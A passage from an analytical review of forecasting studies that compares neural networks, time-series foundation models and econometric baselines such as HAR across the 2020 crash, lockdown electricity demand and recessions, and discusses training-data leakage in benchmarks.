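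Kilic concludes that specialized econometric models forecast volatility better than networks do. In early 2020, a version of HAR that switches between two hidden regimes had the lowest one-day error, at 0.34. ARFIMA, a model in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly, had the lowest error at 22 days. But the ARFIMA result looks suspiciously good, because its squared error fell from 1.00 one day ahead to 0.78 at 22 days, while HAR's rose from 0.87 to 3.37. Forecasts normally get worse further ahead, so ARFIMA may have used data from after the forecast date. The errors of HAR and the networks do rise with the horizon, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy.

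### A network that kept most of its lead

Moreno-Pino and Zohren (2022) report a better outcome for a neural network. Their model, DeepVol, is a convolutional network that forecasts a share's realized variance from the previous day's five-minute returns, while HAR receives only daily summaries of those returns.

Moreno-Pino and Zohren trained DeepVol on half of the shares in the NASDAQ-100 index, using data from the end of September 2019 to January 2020. They then tested it on the other half from February 2020 to September 2021, apparently without refitting it. In another test, over a calmer period, they trained it on a year of data that included the crash and tested it on the same shares from January to September 2021. The table shows how much lower DeepVol's errors were than those of two baselines.

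| Comparison | Calmer test, trained on the crash | Test with the crash, trained before it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, against last value | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| Mean absolute error, against HAR | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| Root mean squared error, against last value | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Root mean squared error, against HAR | 17.9% | 6.6% |

DeepVol's mean absolute error was nearly twice as high in the test that included the crash, but its advantage over the last-value forecast stayed the same. By that baseline, the higher error reflects days that were harder to forecast rather than a loss of skill. But DeepVol's lead over HAR shrank, especially on the measure that gives large errors more weight. The last-value forecast is a weak baseline when volatility jumps from day to day, whereas HAR's weekly and monthly averages smooth out some of that noise.

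Under QLIKE, DeepVol fell from first of 16 models in the calmer test to ninth in the test that included the crash. QLIKE heavily penalizes forecasts that are too low, so DeepVol may have underestimated the variance on some of the worst days. A plain LSTM in the same study followed the pattern in Kilic's results, with a root mean squared error 3% below HAR's in the calmer test and 8% above it in the crash test.

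Moreno-Pino and Zohren conclude that DeepVol adapted quickly to the shock and that the classical models adapted slowly. DeepVol's only input is one day of returns, so a jump in volatility affects its forecast by the next day. But their evidence on speed consists of charts for four shares. All the fitted models made at least one very large error; DeepVol's largest was 275, compared with 266 to 289 for the others.

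The test may also have favoured DeepVol. Four months of training data gave the classical models only about 86 daily values per share, which is very little, while DeepVol learned from thousands of five-minute returns for each of about 50 shares. Since the test lasted about 420 trading days, the averages are also a poor measure of how the models performed during the 23 days of the fall.

### Retraining, risk forecasts and the choice of network

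In *Data-Efficient Realized Volatility Forecasting with Vision Transformers*, Soroka and Arzyn (2025) forecast a share's volatility over the next 30 days from a single day's implied volatility surface. They treated the surface as a small image and used a vision transformer, a network designed for images. For each test year, they trained new models on the preceding one or four years. Every model had a lower $R^2$ in 2020, and the small models recovered in 2021.

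The models for 2021 had been retrained on data that included 2020, so the recovery doesn't show that a model fitted before the pandemic regained its accuracy. Some of the drop in accuracy in 2020 was unavoidable, because a forecast made on 10 February covered the first weeks of the crash, and option prices that day gave little sign of it.

The largest vision transformer had the best score in the study, an $R^2$ of 0.41, but it needed ten years of training data. The data began in 2012, so Soroka and Arzyn could test it only on 2022, and its robustness in 2020 is unknown. They compared the transformers only with another neural network, so a simple regression might have lost as much accuracy.

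Neural networks look better in turbulent markets when they forecast risk. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (Herrig, 2023) used an LSTM that outputs a mixture of two or three normal distributions to forecast value at risk, the loss that an investment should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%. The paper compared the LSTM with two simple methods based on past returns and with GARCH, a standard model in which large price movements raise the forecast of volatility.

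On three share indices, the LSTM did poorly in the calm years 2017–18 but outperformed its rivals overall in the turbulent years 2021–22. Neither period includes the crash. The networks probably had more training data for the later test, including data from 2020, and Herrig found that they needed a lot of data. The extra data may explain the improvement as much as the networks' ability to handle turbulence does.

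*Volatility-Sensitive Forecasting* (Vancsura, Tatay and Bareith, 2026) compared several recurrent networks on shares, commodities, cryptocurrencies and exchange rates in three overlapping periods between 2016 and 2022. Errors rose with volatility, but less for GRU networks than for the others. Adding input variables didn't consistently help.

The paper's abstract mentions no naive forecast for the same periods, so it is unclear how much of the increase in error came from harder data and how much from lost skill. A simple benchmark matters because a GRU may be more robust than an LSTM and still be a worse choice than a simple regression. In Kilic's results, the GRU also lost less accuracy than the LSTM in early 2020, but its squared error was still 43% higher than HAR's.

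### Electricity and staffing during lockdowns

Lockdowns changed the relation between electricity demand and the inputs used to forecast it, typically the calendar, the weather and recent demand. The calendar and weather inputs for a cold Tuesday in lockdown were the same as for any other cold Tuesday, but many offices and factories were closed. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that demand fell during lockdowns by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. Its model used lockdown dates supplied after the event, and the paper still found the change hard to capture accurately.

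The distribution of demand also changed shape. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) shows that hourly demand in Portugal used to cluster around two levels over a year, but clustered around only one in 2020. Per-window normalization can adjust for a lower average but not for this change in shape. The paper also describes Portuguese demand as smoother than before. Unlike in the stock market, worse forecasts in these conditions are more likely to come from an outdated model than from data that is harder to predict.

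*Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) tested a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine on electricity demand. In most cases, none of them captured the new pattern. Training the models further on new observations helped, as did correcting their forecasts with data on people's movements. This correction used a linear regression fitted to the models' errors during the pandemic, and it needed very few observations.

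The success of the movement data supports Zhao and colleagues' argument that a relation can seem to change because the model lacks an input. Electricity use may have depended on people's activity all along, but before 2020 the calendar was a good enough substitute for data on that activity.

Forecasters could learn about a lockdown's effects from a country that had locked down earlier. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) used data from Italy, where the national lockdown began about a week earlier, to anticipate the change in French electricity load. They also updated their model's parameters as new French data arrived. These methods substantially reduced errors compared with models trained only on past data. Their model was a sum of smooth curves, one for each input, so the result is better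 evidence about the value of adaptation than about neural networks.

Some companies relied on people instead. *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems* (Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski, 2020) describes a recurrent network that Amazon used to forecast warehouse attendance, the share of scheduled hours that staff actually work. In ordinary conditions, the automated forecasts were 0.18% more accurate than forecasts that staff could override. But in June 2020 the paper called forecasts based on the past useless in the pandemic and stated that experts outperformed automated systems. The paper gives no figures for these claims, so they are the judgement of people who ran such a system, not test results.

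Their system already retrained the network every week, which reduced its error by 3.9%. It also compared each new value with the previous week's forecast and treated the value as missing if the difference was too large. When a warehouse closed for a week, this rule cut the error of later forecasts from 0.19 to 0.04, because the network no longer treated the week of zeros as normal attendance.

The same rule could do harm in a pandemic because it can't distinguish a brief closure from a lasting change. It would discard the first observations of the new conditions, when the network has no others to learn from. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues therefore added a second rule, under which the system treats an anomaly that lasts too long as a lasting change and keeps the values. As a result, staff still had to flag long anomalies by hand, but these were rare.

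## Are large pretrained forecasters more robust than simple models?

A time-series foundation model might withstand a regime change better than a small model because its pretraining data contain many more kinds of change than any single series. If a network is fitted to one share since 2015, its training data include only one worldwide crash. A foundation model is trained on jumps, slumps and bursts of volatility in thousands of series, from electricity demand to web traffic, and may learn general rules such as how quickly a burst of volatility fades. It also isn't fitted to the series it forecasts, so it can't overfit that series' calm years.

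Large pretrained forecasters may be no more robust than simple models, because training on many series does not mean training on many crises. A pandemic disrupts thousands of series at once, but it is still one event. Little of the pretraining data is financial. Where the corpora are documented, Brini finds that finance and economics supply at most 0.09% of the observations, or 1.02% for a model called Sundial. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, add that financial data have weak signals, shifting regimes and short usable histories. A model that has learned to forecast cycles and trends may predict them in share returns that contain neither.

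Large pretrained forecasters have a better chance of predicting volatility than returns, because volatility is persistent and drifts back towards a typical level, like many of the physical and economic series in the pretraining data.

### Fifty assets before and after March 2020

Brini compared nine foundation models with eight econometric models on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The econometric models were refitted every day on the previous 1,000 trading days. The foundation models worked zero-shot and received the same 1,000 days as context, except for Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), which accepts at most 512. Each model forecast the volatility of a single day one, five or 22 trading days ahead.

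The main benchmark, Log-HAR, is a regression with four coefficients:

$$\ln \hat v = a + b\,\ln v_{\text{day}} + c\,\ln v_{\text{week}} + d\,\ln v_{\text{month}},$$

where $\hat v$ is the forecast of tomorrow's volatility, $v_{\text{day}}$ is the latest day's realized volatility, and $v_{\text{week}}$ and $v_{\text{month}}$ are its averages over the last week and month of trading. Suppose volatility was 4% yesterday and averaged 2% over the week and 1% over the month. With made-up coefficients of 0, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.2, the forecast is $4^{0.4}\times 2^{0.35}\times 1^{0.2}\approx 2.2\%$, before a small upward correction for converting logarithms back to volatility. The model reacts to a crash within a day, but the longer averages stop one wild day from dominating the forecast.

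The table shows each model's QLIKE loss divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. Values below 1 are better than Log-HAR.

| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
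| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Of the nine foundation models, only TTM beat Log-HAR, a four-coefficient regression, at every horizon. Its margin at one day was 1.6%. TTM is also the smallest of the nine, with fewer than a million parameters, compared with 128 million for Sundial. The foundation models differ from one another in accuracy far more than the best of them differs from Log-HAR.

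Brini also split the forecasts at 1 March 2020. Log-HAR's one-day squared error doubled, from 18.9 to 38.0 millionths, but its QLIKE fell from 0.205 to 0.192. Volatility was higher after the split, so the errors were larger in absolute terms but slightly smaller in proportion to volatility. The next table gives QLIKE for several models.

| Model | 1 day, before | 1 day, after | 22 days, before | 22 days, after |
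|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.205 | 0.192 | 0.353 | 0.548 |
| TTM | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0.360 | 0.535 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.204 | 0.192 | 0.400 | 0.639 |
| Sundial | 0.206 | 0.191 | 0.404 | 0.661 |
| Lag-Llama | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.349 | 0.556 |
| HARQ | 0.199 | 0.248 | 0.345 | 0.606 |

At the 22-day horizon, every model's loss rose sharply. A single unforeseeable month could account for most of Log-HAR's increase, even though the higher average can look like a lasting loss of accuracy. Forecasts made in calm February for dates in March were made without any information about the crash. If, for illustration, volatility on those days was four times the forecast, then variance was 16 times the forecast, and each day's loss was $16-\ln 16-1\approx 12.2$. Twenty-two such days would raise the average loss over the nearly 1,500 trading days after the split by about 0.18, compared with the actual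 rise of 0.195.

The rankings stayed largely stable across the split. TTM had the lowest loss at every horizon after the split, though it had been slightly behind Log-HAR at the 22-day horizon before it. TimesFM 2.5 and Sundial kept pace with Log-HAR at the one-day horizon and fell a little further behind at 22 days, so pretraining gave them no visible protection.

Three extended versions of HAR changed rank the most. They add measures of price jumps, of upward and downward movements, or of measurement error. They had the lowest losses before March 2020, but afterwards were among the worst models at the one- and five-day horizons. HARQ, the version that accounts for measurement error, went from 3% better than Log-HAR at one day to 29% worse. Brini's explanation is that the added inputs are estimated from five-minute returns, and that these estimates are noisiest when volatility is high.

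The split is a weak test of the crash because the later period runs to January 2026 and is mostly ordinary trading. The earlier period is also short for the shares. Their data begin in 2015 and the first 1,000 days serve as history, which leaves little more than a year of forecasts.

### Where the smallest model's lead comes from

TTM's advantage at the one-day horizon came from calm periods. After days of high volatility, it did no better than Log-HAR. Much of the advantage also came from the average level of its forecasts. All the models underestimated variance on average, and QLIKE penalizes underestimates heavily, so a model with slightly higher forecasts can score better without tracking changes in volatility any more closely.

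To test this, Brini multiplied each model's variance forecasts by the average ratio of actual to forecast variance over its last 250 forecasts. With the uncorrected Log-HAR still set at 1, the corrected Log-HAR beat the corrected TTM at one day, 0.976 to 0.992. Log-HAR also led at five days, but TTM kept a small lead at 22 days. At short horizons, then, adding a running correction to the regression improves forecasts more than switching to a foundation model.

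The average of the two models' uncorrected forecasts did better than either alone, with ratios of 0.978, 0.986 and 0.982 at the three horizons. Unlike TTM, the average also kept its one-day gain after days of high volatility. The two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.97, but averaging two almost equally accurate forecasts is worthwhile even when their errors differ only slightly.

Pretraining seems to help a neural network compared with training on one series. When forecasting one day ahead, an LSTM fitted to the latest 1,000 days of a single asset had a loss 4.7% above Log-HAR's and beat Log-HAR on only five of the 50 assets. A feedforward network with the same inputs as Log-HAR was 14.2% worse than Log-HAR. At five and 22 days ahead, both networks were about 20% worse than Log-HAR, partly because they forecast the distant day directly. In this setting, that was less accurate than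 forecasting one day at a time, as Log-HAR does.

Brini concludes that TTM's advantage comes from its pretraining on many series and not from the flexibility of neural networks. That is plausible, but TTM had both more data and data from other fields, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Training an LSTM on all 50 assets together would show how much of the difference comes from the quantity of data alone. In Kilic's S&P 500 results, an LSTM with ten years of data was slightly more accurate than HAR in the calm years after 2021.

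### Regressions with regimes built in

Some benchmarks are harder to beat than log-HAR. In the S&P 500 study by Kilic, of the Federal Reserve, a version of HAR that switches between two hidden regimes had the lowest one-day error in early 2020. In the same study's volatility forecasts for 40 US shares from 2015 to 2025, the regime-switching model did best overall at short horizons, while ARFIMA generally did best at 22 days.

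Neural networks and decision trees sometimes beat plain HAR on the shares. Most of those gains disappeared when Kilic compared the best machine-learning model with the best econometric one. Giving every model extra data on the economy, investor sentiment and political risk did not change the broad ranking. A model with two regimes and a few coefficients may therefore capture much of what a flexible network would have to learn from scarce crisis data.

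ARFIMA's result on the S&P 500 looked suspicious because its error fell as the horizon grew. Brini's figures for 40 US shares from the same database are more reassuring, since ARFIMA's squared error doubled between one day and 22 days, as one would expect. At 22 days it was still lower than Log-HAR's (62.1 against 64.1) but higher than TTM's (60.1).

Neither study shows whether a foundation model could beat the regime-switching regression in a crash, because Kilic tested no pretrained models and Brini left out regime-switching ones.

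### Returns and funding spreads

General pretraining did much worse on daily share returns. Rahimikia and colleagues tested forecasts for 2001 to 2023 using data from 94 countries and regions. They measured $R^2$ against a forecast of zero, so a model that finds no predictable pattern should score about 0%. CatBoost, a collection of decision trees trained on returns, scored between −0.25% and −0.03% on US shares. Chronos, a foundation model released in 2024, scored −46.9% with a context window of only five days.

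A simple calculation shows how bad that is. Suppose returns have a mean of zero, a constant variance $s^2$ and no predictable part. The average of the last $C$ returns then has a variance of $s^2/C$. Using it as the forecast gives an expected squared error of $s^2(1+1/C)$, and so

$$R^2=1-\frac{s^2(1+1/C)}{s^2}=-\frac{1}{C}.$$

| Days in context window | Window average, in theory | Chronos, zero-shot | Chronos, trained further on returns |
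|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.0% | −46.9% | −17.0% |
| 21 | −4.8% | −23.8% | −2.3% |
| 252 | −0.4% | −2.5% | −1.9% |
| 512 | −0.2% | −1.4% | −1.9% |

Real returns are more complicated than this because their volatility changes over time. Even so, zero-shot Chronos did worse at every window length than averaging recent noise would in theory, which suggests that it extrapolated patterns that weren't there. It did less badly with longer windows. Further training on returns helped at the first three window lengths but not at 512 days.

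Rahimikia and colleagues also trained models of the same design from scratch, once a year, using only financial data available at the time. At the longer windows, these models correctly predicted the direction of the next return 51.4% of the time, and their simulated trading profits before costs came much closer to CatBoost's, though their $R^2$ was still lower. The scores are averages over 23 years, so they measure how well general patterns transfer to returns rather than how the models behaved in any one crash.

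Results are similar across a wider range of markets. The Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) benchmarks about a dozen methods, grouped into classical, deep-learning and hybrid families, on 25 datasets from share, bond, currency and other markets. On the 12 datasets of returns, no family had a median $R^2$ above zero, the score of the historical average. The medians were −0.03 for deep learning and −0.04 for the classical methods. The means were −0.26 and −0.08, so deep learning's failures were more severe.

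Deep learning did better than classical methods on funding spreads, however, with a median $R^2$ of 0.62 against 0.57. These basis spreads are gaps between two prices or interest rates that should be nearly equal, and they tend to widen when funding is scarce. They also move in recurring ways around the end of each quarter. The Office of Financial Research describes the gain from newer methods as a doubling of predictive accuracy, but its published medians show a much smaller gain. The benchmark supports the view that flexible models help where patterns repeat, but it doesn't separate calm periods from crises, so it can't show whether the gain holds in a funding panic.

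### When the crash may be in the training data

A foundation model released in 2024 may have been pretrained on data from March 2020. If so, evaluating its forecasts for that month involves leakage, and the model can look robust to the crash because its parameters already reflect how the crash unfolded.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct leakage, where the training data included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included related series from the same dates. For example, if a model was pretrained on German share prices through 2020, its training data contains information about the US crash even without any US prices.

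They tested the indirect form with a small transformer trained from scratch. One version trained on seven share indices up to December 2019, and the other on the same indices up to December 2020. Both also trained on unrelated series, and neither trained on the S&P 500, which they had to forecast. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had a mean absolute error of about 190, compared with 217 for the other. For the rest of the test, the errors were nearly equal, at 108.3 and 108.7. The indices made up only seven of the 484 training series.

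The later data improved accuracy in eight of ten training runs, a fairly consistent effect. But only the second version was trained on data that included the pandemic, and the test contained no other crash, so the gain could have come from information about this particular crash or from patterns common to crashes in general. If it came from general patterns, it would be a real benefit of training on crises. Testing both versions on a later crash would help to separate the two explanations.

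Keeping test data out of pretraining is difficult. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets across 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. Datasets also reappear under new names or in new units. One collection contains a copy of Australian electricity demand divided by 1,000, which becomes identical to the original after per-window normalization. Qiao and colleagues add that people can't recognize a familiar series by reading it, the way they might recognize a familiar text.

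### A check by release date

Brini looked for signs of leakage in the volatility results. Few developers publish the date when their pretraining data end, but a model can't have learned from data recorded after its parameter file was last modified. The study therefore compared each foundation model's accuracy before and after that date. Because market changes can also affect accuracy, it measured accuracy relative to four econometric models that learn only from the previous 1,000 days. If leakage had helped the foundation models, their relative accuracy should have fallen after the date.

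None of the 27 tests, on nine models at three horizons, found a significant loss. There is other evidence against leakage as the main explanation. The public corpora contain no known realized-volatility series, and the best-performing model had the least capacity to memorize.

But this check is not very sensitive. The later period has only 83 trading days for TimesFM 2.5 and 250 for TTM. The earlier period may include months of data that were not in pretraining, which would hide part of any effect. The test also averages over all days, so it could easily miss an advantage confined to a few weeks of March 2020. TTM's one-day loss rose from 0.980 times Log-HAR's before its file date to 1.005 times afterward, so it no longer beat this simple regression on data that are certainly new. This is only weak evidence of leakage, because TTM's accuracy relative to the four control models barely changed.

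The control models matter because a before-and-after comparison alone can mislead. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found that rainfall recorded after Chronos's release was easier to forecast than rainfall from 2010 to 2014. Without the controls, a researcher would have concluded that the model did better on unseen data, when in fact the rainfall pattern had changed.

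### How much can leakage help?

Yang and colleagues tested whether Chronos forecasts rainfall more accurately at gauges whose records were in its training data. They matched 299 stretches of daily rainfall, value by value, with Chronos's published training files. They compared its accuracy on these with its accuracy on nearby gauges from the same years that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from its training data, but so did five models whose documented training data included neither group, so those gauges were probably harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the team concluded that any advantage from training on a gauge's own record was below about 5 to 6% of the model's loss.

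They also added copies of rainfall series to a training set and continued training six models on it. Five of the models needed between eight and 80 exposures to forecast the copied series noticeably better than similar series. The sixth, a small version of Moirai, showed no effect after 320. In Chronos's original pretraining, each day of a gauge's record appeared in only about one training example without being mixed with other series.

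These results make it less likely that one copy of a test series spoils a benchmark, but they are less reassuring about a worldwide crash, which a corpus can contain many times, once for every share index whose data cover March 2020. The two TimesFM models in the experiment did learn from near-copies of the test series (correlation 0.99) after about 40 exposures, and from blends of the test series with another series after about 20. The experiment did not test series as loosely related as two countries' share indices. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which Moirai's benchmark scores got worse after it was retrained without the benchmark's own training data.

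Outsiders can't reliably detect leakage by observing a model's behaviour. A low error is weak evidence of leakage, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even if it wasn't in the training data. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead trained each model briefly on the suspect dataset, expecting the error to fall quickly with little change in the parameters if the data were already in the pretraining corpus. To allow for datasets that are easy to learn, they compared the results with those of models that had no pretraining on time series.

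Across 137 datasets and six foundation models, Li and colleagues' best detector had a Matthews correlation of 0.125 with the documented training sources, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raw error alone gave 0.044. The detector may be somewhat better than its score suggests, because they set the threshold high to avoid false positives and the documentation they checked it against is incomplete. It also classified 97% of cases as clean on a benchmark collected after the models' release, but a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 100%, so this result alone is weak evidence that the detector works.

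### Why 2022 can be a cleaner test

Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on dates later than the last training date of any model in the comparison. Under this strict rule, a model whose training data end in 2020 or 2021 can be tested on 2022 but not on March 2020. The market also changed regime in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly to fight inflation and the S&P 500 fell by about a fifth.

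The small transformer from the Covid experiment would qualify, and so would the models that Rahimikia and colleagues retrained each year. None of Brini's nine foundation models qualifies on its file date alone, because the earliest is February 2024. For one to qualify, its developer would have to document that the pretraining data ended before 2022. Later training can introduce leakage too. When Brini trained TTM and Sundial further on share volatility, the added data stopped in 2021 and the test began in 2022. The original pretraining data may still have extended past 2021.

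The 2022 fall in share prices is a cleaner test than the Covid-19 crash, but a milder one. It took months instead of weeks, and the VIX never closed above 40 that year, compared with 82.7 in March 2020. April 2025 may be more useful for newer models, because US tariff announcements pushed the VIX above 50 that month and five of the nine models in Brini's study have file dates before then.

### Simulated series with known answers

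A newly simulated series can't be in any pretraining corpus, and Meyer and colleagues list synthetic data among the possible remedies for leakage. The experimenter also knows the best possible forecast for a simulated series, and so can tell whether a large error came from a poor model or an unforeseeable event, which is hard to do in a real crash.

Take a market with a daily standard deviation of 1% in calm and 4% in crisis, and suppose the chance that today is a crisis day was 2% before trading began. After a return of $r$ percent, the odds of a crisis are

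$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac14\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac1{16}\Big)\right).$$

After a 2% move, the probability that the market is in a crisis is only 3%, while after a 4% move it is 90%. Suppose also that a crisis continues the next day with probability 0.9 and that a calm day is followed by a crisis with probability 0.02. Variance is 1 on calm days and 16 on crisis days, so the best forecast of tomorrow's variance is 1.7 after the 2% move and 13.2 after the 4% move.

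A foundation model that forecasts a variance of 5 after the larger move reacts too little, and unforeseeable events can't explain the error. The same forecast after the smaller move would be a false alarm. Such comparisons would also show whether pretrained models use the information about changes in mean and variance that Choi and colleagues found in the models' internal representations.

How the simulation switches regimes affects what the test measures. In the FinStressTS benchmark, regimes can change only between blocks of fixed length, so a model could in principle learn when to expect a change. Random switching times, as in the example above, remove that regularity.

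Simpler series, such as independent noise, a random walk or an exact daily cycle, can isolate more basic faults because the best forecast is known without calculation. If a model forecasts a simulated random walk clearly worse than repeating the last value would, it must be adding patterns that aren't in the data. Chronos's results on share returns seem to show the same fault, but real returns may contain a small predictable part, which simulated noise does not.

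Good results on simulated data also call for caution, because developers pretrain models on synthetic series too. A model may do well only because the test generator resembles the one that produced its training data. Changing the generator's rules as well as its random numbers makes the test stricter.

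## Does training on crisis data improve forecasts in ordinary periods?

Training a share-price forecaster on crisis years such as 2008 and 2020 might prepare it for the next crisis, but it also affects the forecasts for ordinary days, which are most of the days people use it. Wang, Fu and Fan (2023), in *Stock Price Predictability and the Business Cycle via Machine Learning*, tested both effects on the S&P 500. Training on a recession lowered the error in ordinary periods for 16 of 21 networks, but in the next recession for only 11. The result for ordinary periods is weaker than it looks, mainly because the "ordinary" test days seem to have come right after recessions.

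### The recession experiment

The networks forecast the next day's level of the index from its recent values and four series that summarize how different groups of shares performed. Wang, Fu and Fan divided the data, which run from December 1969 to 13 May 2020, into seven overlapping sub-periods, each spanning two neighbouring US recessions.

Each sub-period had two training sets of equal size. One contained ordinary days and the first recession, which could make up at most half of the set. The other contained only ordinary days from between the two recessions. Both versions of a network used the same validation and test data. The validation data included 30% of the second recession, and the test data consisted of the other 70% and an equal number of ordinary days.

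The team used an LSTM, a GRU and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each window forwards and backwards. Three networks and seven sub-periods give 21 comparisons. The table shows in how many of them the training set with recession data produced better forecasts.

| Measure | Ordinary test days | Recession test days |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 16 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| $R^2$ | 16 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
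| Certainty-equivalent gain | 13 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

The certainty-equivalent gain is meant to estimate the fee an investor would pay for the forecasts. But the paper's formula uses the network's predicted returns, not those an investor would have earned. A network that forecasts steady rises therefore scores well even if prices fall, so the last row is weak evidence of accuracy.

The paper also gives each network's error for recessions. The next table shows how much the squared error changed when the training set included the earlier recession.

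| Recession in training | Recession in test | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | 1973–75 | −65% | −13% | −1% |
| 1973–75 | 1980 | +32% | +40% | +3% |
| 1980 | 1981–82 | +46% | +56% | −4% |
| 1981–82 | 1990–91 | −28% | −40% | +12% |
| 1990–91 | 2001 | −43% | −38% | +2% |
| 2001 | 2007–09 | +10% | +15% | 0% |
| 2007–09 | 2020 | −22% | +12% | −26% |

Training on recession data greatly changed the accuracy of the two LSTMs, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. It had little effect on the GRU until 2020, and the GRU was the most accurate of the three in most sub-periods. Adding the three-month Treasury bill rate as an input did not change the overall pattern. With that input, training on recession data lowered the error during recessions for 10 of the 21 networks.

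Wang, Fu and Fan suggest that training on one recession does little to help forecast the next because their causes differ. In their example, the second row of the table, the 1973–75 recession followed an oil embargo and the 1980 recession followed a tightening of monetary policy, and none of the three networks benefited from training on the earlier one. The third row fits this explanation badly. Tight monetary policy contributed to both the 1980 and 1981–82 recessions, yet training on the first raised the LSTMs' errors in the second by about half.

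*Systemic Risk Radar* (2025) makes a similar argument about a network designed to warn of crashes using correlations between shares. These correlations built up gradually before the dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis, but not before the Covid-19 crash, where the network scored 0.000. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the network rated every crash day as less dangerous than every ordinary day. A lack of warning signs would explain a score near 0.5, but a score of exactly 0 suggests that the relation between correlations and crashes was reversed or that something went wrong in the test.

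### What counted as an ordinary day

Each sub-period consists of the two training sets, the validation data and the test data, in that order. Since the validation data include part of the second recession, the ordinary test days must come after that recession. This places them in the early recovery, so they are not a sample of normal trading.

The last sub-period is the clearest case. If one dates the 2020 recession from the start of February to the start of April, it has 42 trading days, 70% of which is about 29. The data then run for exactly 29 more trading days, to 13 May. The "ordinary" days for 2020 would therefore be 2 April to 13 May, when the VIX stayed above 25. By Kim and colleagues' threshold for implied volatility, 13 of those 29 days were part of the crash itself.

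Networks trained with recession data may have forecast recoveries better because only their training set contained the start of one. This could explain the result without any general benefit from crisis data. The sub-periods seem to start with the first recession, so the ordinary days in the recession training set probably come from the recovery that followed. The other training set starts only after a gap of a tenth of the time between the first recession and the validation data, which is about a year in the last sub-period.

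The two training sets also differ in age. Share prices tend to rise over the years, so prices in the more recent set should usually have been closer to those in the test. That would favour the networks trained without a recession, yet they performed worse in most of the comparisons. Still, the experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of the recession. Bishi and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared equal-sized sets of traffic data with and without weekends, because weekends occur every week.

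The start of the test recession also influenced both versions of each network, because it was part of the validation data. The team used that data to choose the size of the network, the length of the context window (five, seven or nine days) and when to stop training. Even the networks trained without a recession therefore had settings that suited the start of one. This may have narrowed the difference between the versions in recessions, and is one possible reason the count there was only 11 of 21.

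### Could 16 of 21 be luck?

If recession data made no difference and the 21 comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about 3% of the time. But the comparisons are not independent, because the three networks in each sub-period use the same data. In the recession results, the two LSTMs changed in the same direction in six of the seven sub-periods.

A stricter test counts each sub-period once, as improved if at least two of its three networks improved. The 16 improvements could make that true of five, six or all seven sub-periods, giving p-values of 0.45, 0.13 or 0.02 respectively. The paper reports only the total for ordinary days, so we can't tell which p-value applies.

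The missing figures matter more because another count in the paper is wrong. Its introduction states that adding the Treasury bill rate improved 25 of 42 networks, but its tables show improvement in 17. Apparently, 25 is the number of networks that got worse. A later version, quoted in Quantpedia's *Impact of Business Cycles on Machine Learning Predictions*, gives the correct figure of 17. The improvement in ordinary periods appears only in the notes to two tables, and neither version's abstract mentions it. That improvement is also one of six counts, so the chance that at least one would look significant by luck is higher than 3%.

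The networks were also poor forecasters, at least in recessions. The baseline for the paper's $R^2$ is the historical average return, which for prices is nearly the same as repeating the last value. Every $R^2$ in the recession tables is negative, and the best is −0.17. The median is −1.35 for networks trained without recession data, a squared error 2.35 times the baseline's, and −1.62 for networks trained with it.

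If the networks were also less accurate on ordinary days than a forecast that repeats the last value, training on recession data may have reduced their errors somewhat, but repeating the last value would still be better. The result would be more convincing if networks trained without crisis data beat this baseline on ordinary days and adding crisis data widened their lead.

### Why crisis data could help on calm days, or hurt

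Training on crisis data could plausibly improve or worsen forecasts in ordinary periods. Crisis data cover a wider range of inputs, which makes it easier to estimate how the output depends on them. If the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees all month, it is hard to tell how it affects ice cream sales, but a single hot week can make the relation obvious. However, crisis days are also noisier, which makes the relation harder to estimate.

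A simple regression shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the next value's deviation from the mean is $\phi$ times today's deviation plus noise, with the same $\phi$ in calm and crisis. Let a share $c$ of the training days come from crises, in which the deviations are $k$ times as large as in calm periods and the noise is $j$ times as large. Relative to a calm training set of the same size, the variance of the estimated $\phi$ is

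$$\frac{1-c+c\,k^2 j^2}{(1-c+c\,k^2)^2}.$$

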